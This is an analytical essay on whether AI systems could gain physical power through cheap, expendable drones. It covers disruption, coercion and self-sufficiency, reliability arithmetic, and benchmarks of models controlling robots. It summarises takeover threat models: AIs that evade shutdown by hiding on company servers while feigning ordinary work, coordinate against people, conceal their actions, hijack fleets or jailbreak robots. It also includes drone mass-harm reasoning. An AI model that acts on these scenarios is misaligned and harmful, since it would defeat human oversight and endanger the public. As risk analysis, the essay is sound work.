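# Could AI systems gain power over the physical world through cheap, expendable machines?

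## What expendable hardware is and how software can act through it

Expendable hardware means machines cheap enough that their operator plans to lose many of them. Small drones are the usual example. Many accounts of AI risk assume that an AI system, being software, would need human helpers or robots with skilled hands to do much in the physical world. But expendable machines might be enough, at least for some purposes.

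A machine can disrupt a power supply with much less skill than it needs to repair a power line. On 20 November 2026 an Amazon drone delivered a package in Huntington Woods, a suburb of Detroit, then struck a fiber-optic cable as it climbed away and lost a propeller. It came down on a roof and became tangled in power lines, and the utility briefly cut power to a nearby home to remove it, according to The Machine Record's *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable* (2026). The drone needed no skill to have that effect because it only had to reach the lines. By contrast, a repair robot developed by Israel's electric company and Axioma Robotics took millions of shekels and hundreds of hours of planning and engineering, The Jerusalem Post reported. It rides on a lifting platform and uses two arms to fit parts and handle damaged conductors on high-voltage lines, and an operator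 on the ground still approves its work in real time. Similar machines elsewhere also depend on people. An operator steered the robot that fitted a grounding ring to a live line in Gansu in January 2026, according to China Daily's *Live-line work robot debuts in Tianshui, Gansu* (2026), and the one that Hirtz (2025) presented takes two trained line workers.

### Machines, hands and the price of losing them

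All of these machines act through actuators, which are devices that turn a signal into a physical effect, such as motors, valves or rotors. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are launching a research lab for the safety of AI in machines, define "physical AI" as any device with at least one actuator and some degree of autonomy. This definition is broad enough to include machines without hands, but it excludes systems that act only through human intermediaries.

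Dexterity is the ability to grasp and handle varied objects with controlled force. A general-purpose robot is meant to do many physical tasks in unfamiliar places, usually with hands. The Israeli line robot is not general-purpose, because its dexterity is limited to a short list of jobs on one kind of structure. Much of the worry about robots concerns general-purpose ones. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) locates the systemic danger in the combination of advanced AI with high mobility, dexterous manipulation and onboard computing. The argument about expendable hardware does not require dexterous manipulation.

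Either sort of machine might give an AI system physical leverage, which is the ability to change what happens in the physical world, or what people do, by controlling machines. The definition includes what people do because a machine can have an effect without touching anything. A drone over an airport, for example, can stop flights because people respond to it.

Military writers call cheap, losable machines "attritable", but they disagree on what the word covers. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) describes attritable systems as comparatively low-cost ones for which the US Defense Department tolerates a greater risk of loss. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes attritable machines, which must be able to return for re-use, from expendable ones, which need not. DSIAC's *Attritable Unmanned Aircraft Systems Conceptualization and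 Key Players* (2024), a US defence report, uses a spectrum from aircraft the operator intends to lose to crewed aircraft the operator plans to recover. The broad sense is the useful one for the question of AI and physical power, because what matters is whether a plan can survive heavy losses, regardless of whether a few machines return.

Price alone does not determine whether a machine is expendable. *Addressing and Amending "Attritability" of Unmanned Vehicular Systems* (2026), an essay by James Giordano and John Bitterman in Small Wars Journal, proposes a seven-level scale from "fully expendable" to irreplaceable national assets, and ties the middle levels to how fast factories can replace losses. A cheap machine that depends on scarce chips or a fragile supply chain stops being expendable once the stock runs out. Even cheap machines are expensive to lose in large numbers. At $35,000 each,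 the price the essay takes from one American attack drone, losing 10,000 a month costs $350 million in production alone.

In August 2023 the Pentagon announced the Replicator programme, which aimed to field thousands of inexpensive machines by August 2025. Its planners wanted to make combat power harder to neutralise by spreading it over many machines, and to make an enemy spend more on each interceptor than its target had cost. The Congressional Research Service notes that a former defence official counted only hundreds by the summer of 2025. Slow procurement may explain the shortfall better than manufacturing difficulties do, but choosing cheap designs was not enough to get even a very rich buyer large numbers quickly.

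### Four routes from software to physical effect

The oldest way for software to act in the physical world is through people, whom an AI system can pay, persuade, deceive or threaten. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay by Holden Karnofsky, lists this first among the ways AIs without bodies could be dangerous, ahead of operating robots remotely and making money. The approach requires money or a convincing story. Its weak point is that it also requires people who comply and keep quiet, and any one of them may refuse or call the police. Coefficient Giving's *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*, a research note from a philanthropic funder, argues that AI now depends mostly on humans to cause physical harm, and that the most dangerous actions require several people to cooperate.

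Software can also act through connected infrastructure. Power grids, water systems and factories are full of computer-controlled actuators, which their owners power and maintain. In 2015 Russian military hackers broke into the Ukrainian grid and left more than 200,000 people without electricity for several hours. An intruder needs access to the control system and some understanding of the equipment it controls, and can only do what that equipment allows. For example, an intruder can open a circuit breaker remotely but can't replace a burnt-out transformer.

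Expendable machines are a third way for software to act on the physical world. The controller needs a supply of machines, energy for them, a way to steer them (a radio link or onboard software) and a task that is more or less complete once the machine reaches its destination. Someone or something also has to charge the machines, launch them and bring up replacements, and this work tends to involve people.

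General-purpose robots, the fourth route, need the most capable hardware and software. They have to handle unfamiliar objects and rooms, work for long periods, and recover from errors. Developers are working on this with robot foundation models, large AI models trained to turn images and instructions into robot movements. Coefficient Giving cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the largest models for robotic handling are trained with roughly 1% of the computing power used for leading AI models in other fields; data seems to be the scarcer resource. Progress is uneven. Alt and colleagues describe a recent model that works in unfamiliar kitchens and bedrooms, but also tests in which models trained on large robot datasets fail at unfamiliar handling tasks. If this route becomes fully workable, robots could do everything the third route allows, plus repair, construction and manufacture.

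In practice the routes mix, as they would if an AI system hired a courier to set out a box of drones. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, describes a powerful AI with no body of its own that gives humans instructions, orders materials, and controls existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.

### Disruption, coercion and self-sufficiency

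Power over the physical world can mean at least three things: disruption (causing damage or stoppages), coercion (lasting control over people or territory), and self-sufficiency (surviving without people).

In September 2022, the accidental loss of one delivery drone led to a modest power cut near Brisbane. The drone, which belonged to Alphabet's delivery company, Wing, landed on an 11,000-volt line on its way to deliver food and caught fire. Digital Trends reported that the utility, Energex, switched the line off to examine the damage; the crash itself had not cut the supply. *Wing delivery drone crashes into power lines in Australia* (Wessling, 2022) reports that around 2,000 homes lost power for 45 minutes and another 300 for three hours.

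To coerce those same households, someone would have to keep up the pressure after Energex and the police had adapted, know who was complying, and persuade people that compliance would bring relief. To do without people, an AI system would need to do the work of the Energex crew that inspected the line and put it back into service, and of everyone who makes cable, transformers and trucks. Willingness to lose machines is a great advantage for disruption, where it may be enough for one machine in twenty to arrive. For coercion, it helps only while replacements keep coming. For self-sufficiency, it is mostly a disadvantage, since the remaining machines must replace each one lost. Even a long record of successful disruption is therefore weak evidence of an ability to coerce people and almost no evidence of self-sufficiency. Nor does a lack of self-sufficiency rule out disruption, since an AI system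 that could not keep a power station running for a week might still be able to shut one down.

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, makes a similar separation when he considers human extinction. His Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* lists four things an AI would need: extinction as an objective, control of the key physical systems, the ability to persuade humans to help and to hide what it was doing, and the ability to carry on once humans were gone. Vermeer's team concluded that the attempt would fail if any of the four were missing. Expendable machines bear mainly on the second requirement, control of physical systems. They might make the third easier to meet if they took over work that would otherwise need accomplices, but they do little to help an AI carry on without humans.

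Disruption still deserves attention for its own sake. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, a town whose power and deliveries keep failing has lost some control over its affairs even if nobody has taken charge of it. The paper also takes up an older distinction between domination, where AI systems exercise power over people, and incapacitation, where they undermine people's power to get what they want. Disruption is similar to incapacitation, while coercion is closer to domination.

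In a research note, Coefficient Giving follows the researcher Ajeya Cotra in treating self-sufficiency as a precondition for a lasting AI takeover, because an AI that harms the humans who maintain its hardware endangers itself. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate in Asterisk, covers when machines might reach that point. Coefficient Giving also warns that robotic systems "far short of a robot army" could pose catastrophic risks. The two claims are consistent because a catastrophe need not leave an AI, or anyone else, in control.

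### Whose aims the machines serve

Most knowledge of cheap machines in large numbers comes from people using them. Researchers call it misuse when a person directs an AI system towards harm, and misalignment when the system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Ordinary accidents, such as the crashes in Michigan and Brisbane, fit neither definition.

Human use of expendable machines provides some evidence of what an AI could do with them. If a drone can cross defended ground under a human commander, it can also do so under software that steers it equally well. But an army has factories, a budget, trained crews and legal permission, and a misaligned AI would start with none of these. It would have to acquire the means without alerting anyone, or take over fleets that people had already built and connected. Karnofsky thinks the second is more likely by default, since companies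 and governments have their own reasons to put AI systems in charge of robots and military drones. In that case, obtaining hardware would no longer be the main obstacle, and the risk would depend on how well people can secure and supervise the systems that run it.

A coup has always needed soldiers who agree to carry it out. Alt and colleagues argue that a sufficiently automated military would cut the number of people who must agree from thousands to a few at the top. An AI that does exactly what its commander wants would not prevent such a coup, because the commanders would be the ones planning it. Outsiders can also interfere with AI-controlled machines. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments in which researchers worded requests so that AI-controlled robots would break their safety rules, a technique known as jailbreaking.

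### How much the machine decides

An uncrewed aircraft is not necessarily autonomous. US law, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service, defines an unmanned aircraft as one that operates without the possibility of direct human intervention from within or on the aircraft, so one flown by a person with a radio controller a mile away qualifies. Autonomy is a matter of degree, and CSET places autopilots at the low end. Four degrees matter most for drones.

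| Degree | Who steers | Who chooses the target or destination |
|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted | The pilot, throughout | A person |
| Terminal guidance | The pilot, then software over the last stretch | A person |
| Autonomous navigation | Software, throughout | A person, before or during the flight |
| Autonomous choice of target | Software, throughout | Software, within whatever limits people have set |

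The FPV drones common in Ukraine are small aircraft that a pilot flies through an onboard camera, usually on a one-way mission. They began in the first row of the table. Steering and choosing can be separate jobs in other machines too. The Israeli line robot carries out many movements by itself, but its operator approves the tasks.

An AI system could use a simple, remotely piloted drone as well as a person could, because the remote pilot could itself be software. But jamming, which drowns out the radio or satellite signals a drone depends on, cuts off a software pilot just as it cuts off a human one. Moving decisions on board lets drones keep working through some jamming and reduces the need for pilots, but it raises the risk of common-cause failure, where one fault or countermeasure defeats every machine in a fleet at once. For example, a thousand drones with the same software may all make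 the same mistake. In January 2026 the Congressional Research Service judged that swarming, in which uncrewed machines coordinate with one another to carry out a mission, would probably need more progress in AI or communications.

The evidence comes from tests of AI models controlling robots and drones, automated laboratories, the war in Ukraine, commercial delivery fleets, recorded incidents, and forecasts. It is most extensive for disruption. There is little evidence on self-sufficiency besides expert judgement, because no one has yet run even a small economy without people.

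## The argument that cheap machines are enough, and its arithmetic

Different writers supply different parts of the case that an AI system could gain physical leverage through cheap machines. Put together, their arguments amount to five premises:

1. Some effects that matter only require a machine to reach a place, with no careful work once it gets there.
2. Machines that can do this are cheap and numerous.
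3. Software can steer them, many at a time, well enough that some arrive.
4. An AI system could buy such machines or take over ones that people already own, and could keep them supplied for as long as the job lasts.
5. The machines fail for mostly separate reasons, so sending more of them makes up for the losses.

If all five are true, an AI system could bring about those effects without general-purpose robots and with few human accomplices. The conclusion does not cover anything that requires careful work once the machines arrive.

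### Where the premises come from

Karnofsky's essay for Cold Takes bears mainly on steering. Karnofsky assumes an AI that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do, though not one much cleverer than people, and asks how many copies its developer could run. The essay supposes that training the AI takes 10^30 computing operations and that running it takes 10^14 a second. At that rate, the computing power used for training could run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running several hundred million copies for a year each. That is more than 100 times the number of personnel in the US armed forces. Karnofsky wrote in 2022 and was picturing the AI of around 2036, so the figures are only illustrative, but the conclusion depends only on training taking vastly more computation than running.

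A large supply of software workers matters for drones because the number of pilots otherwise limits how many can fly at once. The computer scientist Stuart Russell points out in *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms* that a small terrorist group can use only a few remotely piloted weapons but could use a very large number of autonomous ones, which need no pilots. Copies of an AI would remove the same limit by piloting drones that have no autonomy of their own, as long as the radio links held. People or other machines would still have to charge the batteries.

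Karnofsky accepts that people could make things harder for the AIs by switching off the computers, but he expects the AIs to find somewhere safe from shutdown. Human allies might rent property for them, or they might stay on a company's own servers and pretend to be doing ordinary work. In his account, they would use drones and other military equipment partly to defend such a place. The essay only partly supports the argument that cheap machines are enough, because its AIs use machines alongside human allies, and Karnofsky assumes from the start that the AIs would coordinate against people.

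In a footnote, Coefficient Giving gives two examples of systems "far short of a robot army" that might already pose catastrophic risks: one that could attack particular world leaders, and one that could run biological laboratories by itself. Neither clearly shows numbers replacing skill, because finding one well-guarded person requires telling them apart from others, and laboratory work requires either dexterity or a building designed so that machines can do the handling. The footnote supports the idea that a catastrophe needs less than an army, but it does not show that cheap machines would be enough. The main text leans toward the opposite view, because it mostly emphasizes fully dexterous robots.

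*Drone WMDs Don’t Need Any New Technology* (WMDs are weapons of mass destruction), by Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, gives the most direct support for the idea that machines only need to arrive. Choussat argues that armies still rely on human pilots largely because a drone on a battlefield has to tell the enemy from its own side and cope with camouflage, decoys and defences. An attacker who does not care who gets hurt can do without most of these abilities. Machines could therefore become capable of mass harm to civilians well before they are good enough to pick targets in combat.

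Choussat is writing about human attackers, and expects rogue states and terrorists to gain more than the great powers, which can already deter one another. The essay also describes a threat that goes beyond disruption and could keep a city's residents indoors and cut off from supplies for weeks. Defences would work in some places but cover too little of the city.

Some readers who commented on a forum copy of *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology* were unconvinced. One said that people who want to harm a population at random can already do so by older means, and that telling targets apart remains the hard part in almost every real conflict. Another asked what was new, since conventional weapons could do the same and international law forbids it. Choussat answered that telling targets apart doesn't matter to someone who wants to threaten civilians, and that drones are harder to restrict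 because they have ordinary uses.

That answer seems right for terrorism and deterrence, but it applies less well to AI. An AI system that still depended on people to run power stations and chip factories would have reason to care who got hurt, so it would need to distinguish between targets, which Choussat's attackers don't have to do. Ignoring who got hurt would make sense to it only if it no longer needed people, or if it underestimated how much it did.

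### RAND's case for specialised machines

Vermeer and colleagues start from a different threat, in which someone hijacks robots that homes, businesses and cities already use. A footnote excludes robots that an enemy state builds and sends to war. They compare a hijacked robot to an insider, since it is already in the building and people trust it. In their view, the danger grows with what each machine can do, and is greatest in machines that combine mobility, dexterity and onboard computing. A hacked humanoid could do much of what a person can, far more than a hacked robot vacuum cleaner.

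The paper's main design rule is least functionality, a principle from cybersecurity. A system should have only the functions its job requires, which limits what a fault or a hijacker can do. For example, a robot that never picks anything up should have no arms, and its motors should be no faster or stronger than its task demands. Anyone who wants to add a capability should have to justify it. The paper also lists possible restrictions on mobile robots, and the table shows how the main ones would likely affect a fleet of small delivery drones.

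| Proposal by Vermeer and colleagues | Likely effect on cheap drones |
|---|---|
| Allow only narrow, task-specific AI in robot controllers, and stop general AI from writing or installing controllers without human approval | Small if an AI can still send destinations, because narrow navigation software is enough to reach them |
| Accept radio signals only from authorised controllers, and software updates only by wire at authorised charging stations | Large for commercial fleets, but none for drones that an attacker has built |
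| Limit speed, range of motion and force | Small, because a drone has to fly fast enough to be useful |
| Fit receivers that obey keep-away signals and shutdown commands | Large while the receivers work and nobody has removed them |
| Make robots broadcast their location and status | Helps people spot machines that break the rules, without stopping them |

The authors also suggest banning weapons on civilian robots, fully automated production and delivery of hazardous materials where the benefits cannot justify the risk, and perhaps large autonomous drones that could do great damage by crashing. They acknowledge that few if any restrictions come without an economic cost, that malicious builders would ignore them, and that even honest companies might follow the wording of a ban while defeating its purpose.

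### Whether the two views conflict

Vermeer and colleagues include large drones among the possible bans, which shows that they do not think serious harm requires dexterity. When they claim that specialised robots are safer, they are comparing individual robots. The case for cheap machines concerns whole fleets, and a thousand specialised machines might be more dangerous than one general-purpose robot.

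Least functionality also protects less when a machine's essential function can do harm in the wrong hands, as flight often can. A vacuum cleaner without arms can still clean floors, which is of little use to an attacker, but a delivery drone stripped of everything unnecessary can still fly to an address and drop something.

Much of the remaining disagreement disappears once disruption, coercion and self-sufficiency are treated as separate goals. Mobility may be enough for disruption. The combination that worries Vermeer and colleagues looks closer to a minimum for self-sufficiency, because machines that maintain an economy have to move around, handle things and keep working when a connection drops. Coercion falls somewhere between the two. Vermeer and colleagues also explain how dexterous robots could make disruption worse without taking part in it. If robots have taken over repair work,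 there may be too few trained people left to restore services after an attack.

A difference over priorities remains. Vermeer and colleagues list catastrophic damage only for states and organised groups, not for individuals acting alone. If autonomy removes the need for pilots, as Russell argues, that distinction becomes harder to defend. Russell's remedies also apply earlier, when someone acquires the machines. They include know-your-customer checks by drone manufacturers, geofencing (software that keeps a drone out of set areas) and kill switches built into the hardware. Rules about humanoid robots would not affect a large purchase of simple drones.

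### Many tries at an easy job

Suppose a company uses $500 drones to drop parcels on a doorstep in bad conditions. Only one drop in five lands on the doorstep, and no drone comes back. A success rate that low is not absurd for contested airspace, since Choussat reports that 75% of some types of military drone never reach their targets.

Let p be the chance that one drone succeeds and n the number of drones. If the failures are independent, meaning that one drone's failure doesn't make another's more likely, all n drones fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.2 and n = 20, all the drones fail with probability 0.8^20, or about 1.2%, so the chance that at least one parcel arrives is 98.8%. On average four arrive, so the $10,000 fleet costs $2,500 per success.

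| Chance that one drone succeeds | Drones for a 95% chance of at least one success | Cost of that fleet | Average cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | $2,500 | $1,000 |
| 20% | 14 | $7,000 | $2,500 |
| 5% | 59 | $29,500 | $10,000 |
| 1% | 299 | $149,500 | $50,000 |

When p is small, skill and numbers trade off almost in proportion. If better software raised the success rate from 5% to 20%, the company would need only about a quarter as many drones. With the worse software, it could get the same result by buying about four times as many. Cheap hardware can replace skill in this sense, whether the pilot is an AI or a human.

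Losing machines is still wasteful when there is an alternative. A $10,000 drone that makes 1,000 deliveries before it wears out costs $10 a delivery, far less than $2,500. Expendable machines make economic sense where an expensive machine would not survive either, which is more common in war than in a delivery business.

The formula also applies only when one parcel is enough. If the customer needs ten, 20 drones with a one-in-five chance each will deliver them about 0.3% of the time. The formula also leaves out where the misses land. Suppose each drone has a 5% chance of dropping its parcel on the neighbour's greenhouse. The chance that all 20 avoid the greenhouse is 0.95^20, or about 36%, and every extra drone lowers it. Choussat's point about discrimination has the same structure, because larger numbers work against a sender who minds where the misses land, even though they help one who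 doesn't.

### When every machine fails together

If a single countermeasure, such as jamming, has a 50% chance of stopping the whole fleet, the chance of at least one delivery falls by half, from 98.8% to 49.4%. Another 20 drones would cost a further $10,000 and raise that chance to just under 50%, and no number of identical drones could bring it to 50%.

Using several designs helps more. If the company split its 20 drones evenly between two designs, and each design faced its own countermeasure with an independent 50% chance of stopping every drone of that design, the chance of at least one delivery would be about 69%. With four designs and five drones of each, it would be about 81%. But each new design needs its own software, spares and suppliers, which reduces the savings that made the drones cheap.

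Even an accurate average loss rate is not enough to work out what a fleet could do on a particular day, because it doesn't measure how often drones fail together. Suppose one company's drones each succeed one time in five, independently, while another company's entire fleet gets through on one day in five and fails on the rest. Both companies lose the same number of drones over a year and pay $2,500 per success. But on any given day, a fleet of 20 has a 98.8% chance of at least one success at the first company and a 20% chance at the second.

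Engineers know this problem from systems with backups. Jones (2025), in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a NASA conference paper, puts the typical share of failures with a common cause at about a tenth. For the parcel drones, a tenth of the 80% failure rate is 8 percentage points. Shared causes would then cap the fleet's chance of success at 92%, and 20 drones would achieve about 91%. Jones adds that using more than two or three identical units usually brings little extra reliability when each is already fairly dependable. Because the drones fail four times in five, adding more of them keeps helping for longer. Jones's figure does not cover fleets under attack, where common causes would probably account for more of the failures because defenders deliberately look for shared weaknesses.

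On 14 July 2023 a light-show operator in Melbourne launched 500 identical drones over the harbour and lost 427 of them in the water, although nobody was trying to bring them down. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB, 2025) found that the swarm met winds above the drones' published limit soon after launch, and more than twice that limit on the way to the show area. The ground computer displayed the wind speed, but it gave no warning and the pilot did not know the reading was there. If each drone had had an independent 1% chance of failing, the operator would have expected to lose about five.

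AI control could add another shared weakness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that when many applications rely on the same model, a fault in that model can spread to all of them. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) notes that in a team of AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps, agents built on one model can all fail on the same input. Mixing models from different developers may help less than it seems to. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that such models choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. None of this evidence comes from drones in flight, but if a fleet's AI pilots all misread the same scene, the fleet would lose most of the benefit of its size.

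Identical machines also give a hijacker an opportunity, because one security flaw may expose every machine of a given type. Vermeer and colleagues are most concerned about this case, though a single patch may fix the flaw in all of the machines.

### Fifty steps in a row

Dropping a parcel takes roughly one step. Replacing a burnt-out charger at the drone depot might take 50, including cutting the power, opening the cabinet, undoing each connection and lifting out the old unit. If a robot has a 95% chance of completing each step and any failure is final, it has a 7.7% chance (0.95^50) of finishing the job. At 99% per step, that chance rises to 60.5%. To have a 95% chance of finishing, the robot would need a success rate of about 99.9% at every step.

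Using more robots can help even here, provided each attempt gets a fresh start. Twenty such robots, each working independently on its own charger, would have about an 80% chance of fitting at least one. But the depot may have only one charger, and a robot that shears off a bolt at step 30 leaves the next robot with a harder job. The length of a task matters less than whether the machine, or another like it, can recover from a mistake.

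A robot that succeeds at each step 95% of the time has a 7.7% chance of completing all 50 steps. If it can retry each step once, it fails a step only when both attempts fail, which has a probability of 0.25%. Its chance of completing all 50 steps then rises to 88.2%.

| Success per try | No retries | One retry per step | Two retries per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 60.5% | 95.1% |
| 95% | 7.7% | 88.2% | 99.4% |
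| 99% | 60.5% | 99.5% | more than 99.9% |

These figures hold only if the robot notices each failure, does no lasting damage, and has the same chance on the next try. *AEROS* (2026), which describes a system for controlling robots, includes a small test of the idea. One alignment step failed half the time. Over 100 trials, the robot completed its task 49% of the time with no retry and 79% with one retry. When it could also reset the alignment and plan again, it succeeded every time. The reset helps because it undoes the effect of the failed attempt.

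Noticing a mistake is often the harder part, at least for AI agents in software. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to review the full records of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. The sample includes only failures, so it cannot show how often agents recover, but it suggests that when they don't, they have often overlooked evidence they already had.

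Recovery also takes effort, and weaker models need much more of it. In *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of error recovery, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol needed 21 agent calls per complete recovery, counting failed attempts, while two older open-weight models needed about 400 each. In some runs, the model corrected a mistake and later reintroduced it.

Multiplying the success rates of individual steps gives too pessimistic an estimate for at least some long tasks. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models chains of up to 20 linked software tasks. If the steps were independent, the models' success rates on individual tasks would predict that they complete 41.4% of the longest chains. They completed 74.4%, excluding groups of tasks that contained chains no model could solve. Part of the gap arises because the scoring does not check every intermediate step. The rest may arise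 because a model that handles the early part of a job tends to handle the later part too.

When failures bunch together like this, a 50-step job is more likely to succeed, because every step has to go right and the failures are concentrated in fewer attempts. The same bunching makes a fleet of twenty parcel drones less reliable. Only one drone has to get through, but whatever stops one is more likely to stop the others too. An analyst who assumes that failures are independent in both cases will tend to underrate machines at repair work and overrate them at getting through a defence.

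Toby Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), proposed that an agent's risk of failure stays constant as a task goes on. Doubling the length of a task would then square the chance of success, so an agent that managed one-hour tasks half the time would manage two-hour tasks a quarter of the time. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), Ord has since concluded that the risk probably falls as a task proceeds. The paper argues that average results cannot show whether it does, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks would make the risk appear to fall even if it stayed constant within each task. Repeated runs of the same task can separate the two explanations. Until someone does the equivalent with robots, the 7.7% figure is useful as a baseline but not reliable enough to use as a forecast.

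### Replacing what is lost

A fleet that has to work for more than a day needs replacements. If a fleet of 1,000 drones loses 5% a day, keeping it at full strength takes 50 new drones a day, or 1,500 a month. At $500 each, that is $25,000 a day. If the supply stops and the loss rate stays the same, the fleet falls below half its size in 14 days and has about 215 drones left after 30.

With a steady supply, the fleet settles at the size where losses equal deliveries, which is the daily supply divided by the daily loss rate. A supply of 50 drones a day sustains a fleet of 1,000 if 5% are lost each day, but only 500 if 10% are lost. A defender who can double the loss rate can therefore halve the fleet without disrupting production.

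Whether cheap machines are enough depends partly on how an AI system gets them. A hijacker gets only what the owner has at the time and can't count on the owner to buy more. A hijacked fleet might therefore be enough to cause a day of disruption but not to keep up pressure for a month. An AI with money could order replacements, but would depend on manufacturers and shippers who might notice the pattern of orders.

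The calculation also counts only drones. If no people remained, machines would have to replace the chargers, trucks and factory equipment as they wore out, and then the tools that made them. Many of those replacements involve long tasks like the depot repair, and may involve equipment that exists only in small numbers.

### Where numbers can stand in for skill

Wan and colleagues also ran each task five times, which gives a rough idea of when extra tries make up for a weaker controller. The best and worst of the 19 models were only 7 percentage points apart when one success in five was enough, but 44 points apart when all five attempts had to succeed. They note that an agent whose actions have side effects on real systems can't retry without consequences. Disruption with cheap machines comes closest to the case where one success is enough, because a drone that fails may cost its sender only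 the price of the drone. Extra tries help less if misses reveal who sent the drones, or if people protect the target after the first few.

Coercion requires repeated success. Suppose the parcel company has promised at least one delivery every day for 30 days. Sending twenty drones a day gives a 98.8% chance of a delivery on any given day, but only about a 71% chance of an unbroken month. Nine more drones a day would raise that to 95%, so adding drones is enough if nothing else changes. But if there is also a 2% chance each day that someone finds a lasting way to stop the whole fleet, the chance of completing the month is at most 55%, regardless of how many drones the company buys. A threat can survive a missed day better than a delivery promise can, but the longer the pressure has to last, the more it depends on adapting faster than the defenders do, which takes skill.

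Whether cheap machines are enough also depends on how people respond. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played senior US officials facing a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants wanted very different and incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, an AI or someone else, and many thought current capabilities would be insufficient to counter such an attack. A role-play cannot show what AI agents could do, but this one illustrates how confusion about who is responsible may prolong a disruption, though such confusion would get in the way of coercion.

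A self-sufficient group of robots can make up for a lack of skill with numbers only where spare equipment is plentiful and mistakes are easy to reverse. A thousand clumsy robots could sort scrap, but having a thousand of them would not make it safer to repair the only working machine of its kind, because one bad mistake might ruin it permanently.

All of these calculations take the success rate, p, as given, and the 20% in the parcel example is an assumption. Defenders would try to lower the real rate from the first day. The calculations also leave out how much damage a success would do, whether an AI system would want the result, and whether it could gather the machines without anyone noticing. Measurements can at least narrow the range for p, starting with how well current AI models steer a machine when nobody is trying to stop them.

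## Tests of AI models operating robots and drones

In November 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) covered ten household and light industrial tasks. For each task, a model had five practice runs, from which it kept only the notes and code it wrote. It then had ten scored runs, in scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

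Results varied widely between tasks. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every run of the navigation task. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack. In the laundry task, no laundry ended up in the washing machine with any model. The robot's hands could do some tasks, since Astra had perfect scores at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor.

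Google DeepMind reported a higher success rate in real factories, on a much narrower task. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the company's newest vision-language-action model, a kind of robot foundation model. On working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, Apptronik's humanoid Apollo 2 moved metal brackets from bins to containers in the order the line needed them. It succeeded 96% of the time, according to *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report. The report adds that Google did not disclose the number of attempts or the robot's pace. If the 96% counts individual brackets, the robot failed on one in 25, and someone has to catch each error before it reaches a car.

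General models are quickly getting better at handling objects. XDOF, a robotics infrastructure company, tests them on 16 tasks with real two-armed robots, repeating each task 30 times. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2%, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The newer model also tied a knot and unfolded a T-shirt. Other models had failed to unfold the T-shirt in all 143 earlier valid attempts.

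Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many such benchmarks into one index, in which two general language models now rank above every specialised robot model. For two years the top-ranked model's odds of outscoring a fixed older model doubled about every five months, but since September 2026 they have doubled about every five weeks. But on the hardest tasks of one benchmark with real robots, the best language model finished only one in ten, and each success took about 30 minutes and $115 of computing. Playground, which sells robot evaluations, calculates that the best model would finish nine in ten within a year if the recent pace continues, or about a quarter at the earlier, slower pace. The recent pace is based on only three months of data, so it is unclear which forecast is closer.

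Playground suggests that AI companies may have begun training their models specifically for robots, because the newest leading models do much better than their coding skill would predict, but its public results cannot confirm this. Earlier gains seem to have come without such training, at least at Anthropic, where researchers attributed them to general improvements in the models.

### A slow planner and a fast controller

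A legged robot falls over unless something adjusts its joints many times a second. The legged robots in *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) needed roughly 83 commands a second, but the language models tested could issue only one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. GPT-6 Astra ran into the same limit when someone had it control a four-legged robot directly at 50 commands a second. The robot ran for only five seconds, according to 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026).

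Engineers usually split the work between a language model, which decides where to go or what to pick up, and a faster program, which turns each decision into motor commands. On a drone, the fast program is the flight controller. *Robot builds a robot’s brain* (2025) compares the flight controller to the part of the human brain that keeps a sleeping person breathing, because it holds the drone level without a pilot's input. The pilot, whether a person or an AI, only has to tell it which way to go.

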